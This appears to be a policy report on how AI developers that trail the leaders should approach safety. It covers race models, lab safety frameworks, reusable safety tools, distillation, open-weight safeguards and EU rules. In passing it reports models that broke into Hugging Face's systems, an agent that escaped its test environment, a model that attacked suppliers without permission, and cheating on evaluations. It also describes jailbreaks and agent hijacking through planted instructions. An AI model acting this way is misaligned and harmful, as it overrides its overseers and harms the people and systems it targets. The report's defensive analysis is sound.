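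One company's restraint can reduce risk even if its rivals promise nothing. When one of Gan's three labs almost stops capability research, the other two cut the share of compute they devote to it from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that bound all three to the same limit would reduce the risk to 6%. Of the 18-point drop from one lab's restraint, about 14 points come from its own models being less dangerous, and only about 4 from its rivals slowing down. A follower whose models add little to the danger could expect mainly the smaller effect, from rivals slowing down. Even that is uncertain, because rivals may speed up in response to modest restraint when the prize is smaller.

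*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact between states in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large.

A country might instead consider building a cautious developer of its own. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed, but that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances by entering the race. The result therefore depends on more than the number of competitors.

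### Do cautious developers hand the lead to reckless ones?

Some people fear that voluntary caution makes things worse. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum post, sets out the argument; "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The post has four premises:

- More capable companies improve faster, because they attract more investment and have better models to help with research.
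- Cautious companies improve more slowly, because safety work takes compute and failed tests take time to fix.
- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without regulation, mainly the cautious companies adopt new safety methods.

So each new voluntary safeguard slows the companies that care most about safety, until reckless ones lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that those willing to abandon safety may be the first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

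Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on the sizes involved. If *p* is the chance that a reckless developer wins, then

total risk = *p* × risk from the reckless developer + (1 − *p*) × risk from the cautious one.

Suppose the reckless developer's chance of winning the race, *p*, is 30%, and the risk is 40% if it wins and 15% if the cautious developer wins. The total risk is then 22.5%. If extra precautions cut the cautious developer's risk to 10% but raise *p* to 35%, the total risk falls to 20.5%. If they instead raise *p* to 45%, the total risk rises to 23.5%.

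Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model this situation between two states. Each state either races towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. In a case they call Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. If losing is worth nothing, the follower has a 27% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and technological uncertainty is moderate, the model predicts Subversion when a catastrophe would be roughly 0.7 to 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The leader's pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 27% to 44%. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to less than 7%, but only because the model assumes that a pause removes all danger from the leader's own system.

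The premises are also weaker than they look. If leads grew by themselves, followers would have fallen steadily further behind, but the measured lag has stayed at several months. Automated AI research could change that. The post's author considers the second premise the weakest, since safer companies may avoid costly failures or attract business customers. Caution can still lose a company business. The post gives the example of Anthropic, which the US government designated a supply-chain risk, keeping federal contractors from using its products.

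The third premise is nearly true by definition. Some evidence supports the fourth, including CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's model was much easier to jailbreak than American ones. But in that case the less careful developer was behind, and a follower that relies on distillation would slow down when the leader did.

Racing has costs that the argument leaves out. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. The post itself recommends more work on binding rules rather than less caution, which fits Gan's finding that a common rule achieves far more than one lab's restraint. The argument is also weak for most followers, because a company that is not about to overtake the leader has no lead to give up.

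### What the models leave out

In several of these models, the race ends when somebody wins, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state could still build its own superintelligence. AI companies release new models every few months, so a company that falls behind through caution may catch up, and each can respond to what the others did last time. Fudenberg and Koh model such responses between two companies and find that the threat of a future race can sometimes restrain both.

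The models also mostly treat disaster as a single event that ruins everyone. A developer loses customers and money from smaller failures, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. Those failures may also lead governments to regulate its rivals too. Stafford and colleagues tested a version in which the damage falls only on the state that caused it. Their main results held because the wish to win still led states to take risks.

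Finally, the players in these models are nearly always contenders for the lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two equal players and acknowledges that the real race may include companies and smaller states. Most followers do not hope to win. A government that buys foreign models, or a company that adapts open-weight ones for local customers, gives no leader a reason to hurry. Its caution protects its own citizens or customers but does little to slow the race. If it wants to influence the leaders, it has to do so as a customer, a supplier or a regulator, and these models do not include those roles.

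## What should a company that is behind spend its safety effort on?

A developer that trails the leaders usually has few safety researchers and little compute to give them. It can use both to make its own models safer or to do exportable safety research, meaning work that another organisation, usually a leader, can adopt. Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) makes a short case for exportable research. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they are misaligned.

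### Ten people at a careless company

Shlegeris thinks safety planning too often assumes a responsible developer with a large lead. He defines a very careful developer as one that wants less than a 1% chance that its models escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to defeat the safety measures. He doubts competition will allow this much care, so he plans for a company that is in a hurry and does not take misalignment seriously, but has ten employees who do.

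The ten safety staff can collect evidence of danger, add safeguards, or work towards a model that people could trust with further safety research. They have little influence, so letting them continue must be less trouble for the company than firing them. Their safeguards must use little compute, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's total. The safeguards must also require almost nothing from colleagues, though the methods can be complicated if the team can handle the complexity itself.

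What a company that is behind should do depends on how many companies are at the front. If one careless company is clearly ahead, most of the danger comes from its systems. Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies behind it should "maybe" prioritize research the leader can use over reducing the risks from their own models. He expects far more people who worry about catastrophe to work outside the leading company than inside it, and they could multiply what the ten people inside achieve.

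If several companies are equally advanced and some are careless, he instead advises worried staff at the careless ones to concentrate on stopping their own employer from causing a disaster and to leave research that benefits everyone to people elsewhere. A responsible company would then do that research, but it would have to persuade several careless companies to adopt the results.

Shlegeris gives no estimate of how much exporting would achieve. The choice depends on three quantities:

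share of total risk removed = leader's share of the risk × chance of adoption × reduction if adopted.

Suppose the leader's systems account for 80% of the total risk and the follower's for 2%. If the follower halves the risk from its own models, it removes 1% of the total. With the same effort, it could develop a method that would cut the leader's risk by a tenth, or 8% of the total, if the leader adopted it. The expected reduction is 1.6% of the total if the chance of adoption is 20%, and 0.4% if the chance is 5%. Developing a method for the leader is the better choice when the chance of adoption is above 12.5%.

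If the follower publishes its weights, and so gives up control of its models, its share of the total risk might be 10%. Halving its own risk would remove 5% of the total, and exporting would need a 62.5% chance of adoption to remove as much. So exporting makes most sense for a company that keeps its weights private and whose models add little to the danger. Even that company should start with basic safeguards on its own products, because the first ones usually take few resources and its customers bear the harm if it leaves them out.

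### Would a careless leader adopt anything?

Several people who commented on the essay think Shlegeris is too optimistic about adoption. One argues that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work, and that large companies run complicated systems, so a team that has just got something working does not want to touch it again. The commenter thinks monitoring that reviews the company's internal use of AI after the fact is a likely exception, especially if it also produces analyses the company wants. In reply, someone objects that this view generalises from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most.

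People also disagree about the 3% of compute. If compute followed headcount, ten people among a thousand researchers would get 1%. The commenter who persuaded Shlegeris to go higher thinks the team could get more because some of its requests would be so obviously reasonable. The critic would give the team about 0.3%, because safety work needs less compute than capability research and is worth less to a careless company, but thinks it could still do useful work with that. Another commenter suspects that 3% of a company's compute would be more than OpenAI promised its former superalignment team. That promise was a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured at the time, spread over four years.

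Other comments describe ways a company could shut the ten out altogether. Managers might restrict information so tightly that a safety team could not see what other teams were doing. They might decide that people worried about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. If AI automates most of the research, a small trusted group could run the most dangerous project in secret. The company can also block its staff from publishing evidence of danger, and it may distrust evidence that outsiders find.

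Events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that a leading company will sometimes accept safety measures that use more compute or delay training. One of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's tests suggested that another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. In August, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

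OpenAI has many more than ten people working on safety, so a truly careless leader might respond differently. Still, OpenAI's response suggests that a leader is much more likely to adopt a safety method after a serious incident. A follower that wants its method adopted should test and document it before an incident happens, because a company under pressure will probably choose from methods that already exist.

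The objections also narrow down which research is worth exporting. A method that depends on the follower's own training process is of little use to anyone else, but other labs are more likely to adopt one that a single team can run on an unfamiliar model at low cost. Another commenter points out that the leader has a commercial reason to adopt a safety measure if it also improves the main product, for example by catching jailbreaks. The follower still cannot test its method on the leader's unreleased models, and a method that works on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one.

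### What Anthropic promises when ahead, level or behind

One reader of the essay found it hard to imagine any company giving way to a leader it considered irresponsible, partly because companies cannot tell how far ahead their rivals are. The reader suggested that companies find ways to prove a lead without revealing their methods, and commit to giving way under agreed conditions. Anthropic has made related conditional promises in its safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

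Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a GovAI analysis, traces how the framework's treatment of competitors changed. At first, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. The next version let it consider doing so if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause whenever Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. The company used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were lax, but it now starts from looser ones and tightens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

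The current rules are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is automating research, and seems likely to keep accelerating. The appendix describes three scenarios, which lead to these duties:

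| Anthropic's position | What it knows about rivals | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Level or behind | Strong evidence that all rivals with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
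| Level or behind | One such rival cannot make the argument, or the evidence is unclear | No required delay |
| Any | Strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to catch up, without necessarily delaying |

The third row follows from what the appendix leaves out, and it may be the most common case. Anthropic needs strong evidence about all its rivals before it has a duty to delay, so a single careless or secretive rival is enough to remove that duty. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it promises to keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

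These rules give followers some influence over Anthropic. If Anthropic is ahead, its duty to delay ends when a follower comes close enough that the lead is no longer significant. Anthropic may still have to match the follower's standard if the follower can show that its own models are safe. Otherwise, both duties to delay lapse. A follower approaching this level of capability therefore has good reason to spend money on a safety argument that outsiders can check. The argument would make no difference for a follower that is still years away, though Anthropic does not define "soon".

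The last row shows how a follower's safety work could spread to the leader. Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, but only if the competitor has put it into use, so a research paper alone would not be enough. In this case, the best way for a follower to improve the leader's safety may be to protect its own models and publish what the protection cost and how well it worked.

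Williams and Freund think the 2026 changes make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. On balance, they still prefer a policy the company will follow to one it would abandon under pressure. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could force it to pause. They suggest promises that would not depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing or investment for safety goals. A follower could make the same promises at a fairly low cost.

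### Small marginal risks add up

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer judge a model by the risk it adds beyond what others have already released. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explicitly includes one. If another developer creates or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

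The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). In a less conspicuous passage, OpenAI also lists the risk from other companies' models among the factors its safety advisers weigh in every decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, without attaching the same conditions. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 but was still using it in September, when *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

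OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It sets an absolute test, under which OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless added safeguards bring the risk down.

Anthropic does not promise to stay more protective than a careless rival, but it must explain its decisions in more detail. If it goes ahead with a model partly because rivals already pose similar risks, it must publish what it knows about those rivals, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve the decision.

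Other companies apply the same idea in different ways in their frameworks. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its framework from the same month, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that added nothing to existing tools would pass. xAI's framework of August 2025 set a fixed limit of answering fewer than one in twenty requests for restricted information. Mistral AI and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba did not sign that promise.

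A follower can use marginal reasoning more easily than a leader, because there is nearly always a stronger model on the market to compare its own with. The trouble starts when many developers reason this way. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by AI is 2%, and ten developers each release a model that independently adds a 0.5% chance. Each could call its own contribution small. The total is then

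1 − 0.98 × 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 6.8%,

which is more than three times the original risk. The tenth developer sees a world where the risk is already 6.3%, so its own half a point looks smaller than the first developer's did. If the rule were relative, and each developer could raise the existing risk by a quarter, ten releases would take it from 2% to almost 19%.

The marginal-risk argument, that a new model adds little danger when similar ones are already available, is sounder for misuse than for accidents or misaligned behaviour. If a criminal can already get the same help from one freely available model, a second adds little risk, and ten may be barely worse than one. But every developer's systems can fail on their own, whatever other models exist. A company that is behind should therefore not extend the argument from misuse to loss of control without separate evidence.

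OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the careless developer limits the damage but does not prevent a general decline in safeguards. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 10 and a fourth has safeguards rated 4. Under this condition alone, each of the three could drop to 5, and a newcomer at 2 would let them drop to 3. The condition on overall risk is meant to stop this, but each company judges it alone. It would work better if developers measured added risk from a fixed date rather than from the latest release and divided a total allowance between them, though no single company can impose such a limit on the others. If the total in the earlier example could rise only from 2% to 3%, each of the ten developers could add about a tenth of a point.

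### Does a safety-minded company have to stay near the frontier?

OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not promising to pause on its own, arguing that careful companies that fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research.

There is good evidence that a company near the frontier can influence others. According to Williams and Freund, eleven more companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic, and the frameworks became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. A little-known developer with a weak model would probably not have had the same effect. This influence can also lower standards, so Williams and Freund worry about who will copy Anthropic's weaker promises.

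The case for having a frontier model to do safety research is strongest for dangers that appear only in the most capable systems. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a company six to eight months behind could not have studied it. For many other problems, such as flattery, a somewhat older model is good enough. A company without a frontier model can also influence a leader by producing research that the leader can use, although its methods may be harder to test.

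Several of the race models suggest that each additional contender near the frontier may give the leader a reason to cut corners. The money and staff a company uses to keep up also can't go to safety. And the argument for staying near the frontier is convenient for the companies that make it, since it recommends what their investors want anyway. One way to test their sincerity is to see whether they use the influence they say they need. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic has done less to obtain stronger regulation than its own reasoning implies it should, though they grant that the political climate is difficult.

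A company with a lead of several months over most of its rivals can evidently pause briefly for safety without losing its position. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company called this "a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, but it was still among the three leaders in December. A year-long pause might make a company lose its position, but nobody has tried one.

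The argument for staying near the frontier is weaker for a company that is already behind than for a leader, because the company would have to close the whole gap and would add a contender to the race rather than keep an existing one in it. Catching up for the sake of safety makes sense only if the company has good reason to expect that it will behave better than the rivals it overtakes, and keep doing so under the pressure that led Anthropic to loosen its promises. A company without that confidence can do more good by working on safeguards for its own users and methods that others can adopt.

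Some leaders would prefer not to face this choice alone. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. Such rules would keep careful companies from being left behind. But as Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

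## How much of the leaders' safety work can a follower reuse?

A follower with few safety researchers can use the training methods, tests, software and warnings about attacks that leading companies, government institutes and nonprofits publish, mostly for free. A company that trains its own models can use more of this work than one that adapts somebody else's. A government that builds no models can still use the tests and software on the models it buys.

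### What can be copied

Safety work is easiest to reuse when one team can describe it completely and another can apply it to a model the first team has never seen. Many published training methods meet this standard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove text about dangerous biology from training data, and the researchers released their code and models. Any developer can apply the method the next time it trains a model from scratch.

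Test suites and open tools are just as easy to reuse. In July 2026, the American agency CAISI assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon University test of browser attacks later used on Kimi K3. It ran the test in Inspect, a free testing framework from UK AISI. It also used CTF-Archive, a set of 285 security puzzles that CAISI has made public. A follower's staff could use the same tests and software. They can also adapt a sample safety framework that METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put in the public domain for companies to use.

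A follower that borrows a test still needs people who can interpret the results. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a team that looks only at the final scores may misjudge a model. Since developers can tune their models to public tests, a follower should also write at least a few tests of its own and keep them private.

Classifiers, monitoring systems and threat intelligence are only partly reusable. A classifier here is a separate model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A follower can run Shieldstral on its own servers in front of its own model, but it still has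 to write rules that suit its users, check how many harmless requests the classifier blocks, and respond when attackers find a way round it.

A monitoring system watches what AI agents do and alerts staff to suspicious actions. It depends on a company's own logs, software and procedures, so a follower can reuse the design more easily than the system itself. In July 2026, UK AISI published early lessons from its attempts to defeat leading companies' internal monitors. A follower can use those lessons to avoid repeating known mistakes, but it has to build and staff its own monitor.

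Threat intelligence is information about who attacks AI systems and how. Anthropic's 2025 report on hackers who misused its coding agent showed other companies what such a campaign looks like, though Anthropic banned accounts only on its own service. This information helps only developers that act on it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports a May 2026 test on DeepSeek V4 Pro of a jailbreak that someone had already posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It worked every time without changes.

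A developer can learn little about one model's behaviour from tests of another. In September 2026, UK AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than OpenAI's previous models. If good results don't carry over from one OpenAI model to the next, a follower can't assume they carry over to a model with different training data and design.

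### What distillation carries over

A follower that builds a product on a leader's hosted model keeps most of the leader's protections, because the classifiers and monitors run on the leader's servers. It mainly has to test what it adds, such as access to customer records or permission to make payments. A follower that uses distillation gets only what its own model can learn from the answers of the leader's model.

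A follower's model trained on answers from a leader's model can learn style, reasoning and factual errors along with useful skills. It can also learn to refuse dangerous requests, but only if the follower keeps the refusals in its training data. A follower that wants a more capable model has a reason to remove them. The follower cannot copy the leader's classifiers this way, since they are separate from the model.

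The classifiers may still limit what a follower's model learns. In July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76% with their outer safeguards switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little about hacking.

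If this explanation is right, a leader's safeguards also make some followers' models less dangerous. But other factors, such as less compute or weaker skills on long tasks, could also explain a low score, and nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes in a joint report on Chinese models that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Even if that is true, it does not show which safety behaviours were copied too.

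Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student" on 10,000 of these examples. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

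Cloud and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a harmful trait, using as the teacher a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with none for the original GPT-4.1 and under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

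These traits passed reliably from teacher to student only when both started from the same base model. For example, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student, but not one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, apparently because they share a starting point.

A short calculation shows why the base matters. Let Δ be the change in parameters that turned the base model into the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix that says how much each output changes when each parameter changes. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about *J*Δ. A student that starts from the same base and learns to imitate those outputs takes a training step in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The part of this step that points towards the teacher is proportional to

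Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, whatever the training text is about. So a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer in every respect, including the preference for owls. If the student starts from a different base, its parameters don't correspond to the teacher's and the argument fails.

A company that trains its own base model on a leader's answers should worry mainly about faults visible in the text, such as flattery, which it can look for and filter out. A company that trains an open-weight model on the outputs of another version of the same model has a harder problem, because filtering the text may not remove a hidden fault. It needs to know how that other version was made and to test its own model's behaviour directly.

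### How long safeguards last in open-weight models

A follower that downloads a leader's open-weight model gets whatever safety training the model has had. The follower, like anyone else who downloads the model, can also remove that training by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer are consistently enough to undo the methods developers designed to prevent such tampering. A step is one update of the model's parameters, and training a model from scratch takes many thousands.

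Well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which small, apparently harmless changes did this, and standard tests often missed the damage. A hospital or bank that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if the original developer did them well.

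O'Brien and colleagues tried to make safeguards last by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. They used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Their filter first searches each training document for suspicious terms, using a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. More than 90% of the training documents pass this search. A small classifier then screens the rest for removal. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

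O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. For comparison, they also added safeguards to models after training. One such method, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing when it encounters harmful material.

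Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the target biology but did not lower their scores on general tests. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. UK AISI, which took part in the research, notes that Anthropic has also used filtering to reduce harmful capabilities while keeping useful ones.

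A tenfold increase in resistance may not be much, because the longest attack used only 300 million tokens. That is about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text, and a determined group could train on far more. Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against that, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. The models tested were small and knew fairly little biology. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half the questions correctly on a test where guessing would get a quarter right. A frontier model might infer some of the missing knowledge.

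Results are less encouraging for specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research in which filtered models retained harmful knowledge that common techniques could recover. In October 2026, UK AISI found that filtering worked well and selectively in open-weight protein models, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

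Only followers that train their own models from scratch can use filtering. A company that adapts an existing model cannot remove the documents that model learned from, though it can choose a base model whose developer filtered the data. Filtering is probably also less suitable for hacking than for biological weapons, because ordinary programmers and defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

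### Are followers' models less safe?

The most detailed public comparisons come from CAISI. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It tested the jailbreaks described earlier and also agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent abandon its user's task. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

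Ten months later, CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI added a known jailbreak. But it never refused to help build a working attack when nothing in the request sounded malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, and in more detail.

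UK AISI and CAISI got a similar result when they jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into a simulated network.

CAISI has an interest in these results. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". An August commentary by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites CAISI's five reports on Chinese models to argue for going "on offense" against China's AI developers. A government in Europe or Africa choosing between American and Chinese models therefore has good reason to look for other evidence.

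Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found much the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused all of their direct dangerous requests, but each of three simple ways to get around its safeguards worked at least 98% of the time. They used DeepSeek's own online service, whereas CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers, so its tests may miss protections that developers add to their online services.

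The Next Web reports that SaferAI, another nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and that it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not complete the test. GLM-5.2's safeguards probably respond more to openly malicious wording than to the task itself, which would explain why CAISI, by contrast, found that the model refused most malicious questions about hacking. UK AISI also reported in July 2026 that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of these testers is Chinese, and the British government is an American ally, but they used different tests and reached compatible conclusions.

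Weaker capability does not seem to explain the difference. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the American models it tested for security and safeguards. The way a company distributes its model explains part of the difference. American companies screen requests to their closed models with classifiers, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets only the model. Priorities matter too, since V4 Pro's developer could have blocked a jailbreak that was public before the model's release.

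Closed models have failures too. FAR.AI also found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on almost any request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the developers can still fix these models because they host them. Wei (2026) argues in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models are not inherently safer. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. A high refusal rate therefore has a downside, because defenders sometimes need help with the same tasks as attackers.

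Nearly all these comparisons concern people who misuse or hijack a model. There is much less evidence comparing how often leaders' and followers' models do harmful things that nobody asked for. The best-known recent cases involve leaders' models, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5 on real targets during a UK AISI test. This may be because leaders' models are more capable or because testers watch them more closely. A buyer should not assume that a model that refuses more requests also behaves better when it works alone.

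### When a model can rely on another's assessment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lets a developer reuse part of an earlier safety assessment. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The main test is whether a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, so many followers are not covered. For companies that are covered, the Code reduces some duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

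A full assessment must have found the reference model's risks acceptable, and the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, must have received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve, even without such an assessment. In either case, there must be no good reason to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable, and the company relying on it must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models and about any model for which it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the parameters.

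The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from small differences that do not materially add to the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

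A company that lacks information about the reference model must allow a wider margin of safety. If the new model qualifies, the developer saves the following work:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent outsiders before release | Required if the developer can find qualified testers | Not required |
| Free access for independent testers after release | Required | Not required |
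| New report to the AI Office every six months | Required for a company's most capable models, unless nothing has changed or a better model is about to replace them | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk |
| Public summary of the safety report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies. For a small company, the largest saving is probably from avoiding outside testing. Small companies whose models do not qualify can ask the AI Office for help with that testing, and they may submit less detailed reports.

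The provision is of limited use to followers. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains its purpose using Anthropic's models. If the company has shown that its largest model, Opus, is safe, it should have little extra to do for the smaller Sonnet and Haiku with similar safeguards. A follower cannot normally use Opus as a reference because it lacks the model's parameters and Anthropic's internal records. It would need either a fully assessed open-weight model with the developer's documentation, or a leader willing to share a model's parameters and documentation in confidence. A leader could offer this access to support safer followers.

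The provision could also let unsafe models through. Lower scores are weak evidence of safety. GLM-5.2, for example, is less capable than the leading American models but answers more dangerous biology questions. The third condition should exclude such a model, but it covers only differences the developer knows about, and a developer that does little testing will know of few. Careless testing can also help a model qualify, since a badly run benchmark makes it look less capable. Under the Code, benchmarks should be rigorous, but the developer runs them itself, and once its model qualifies, it no longer has to use outside testers, who might notice a mistake.

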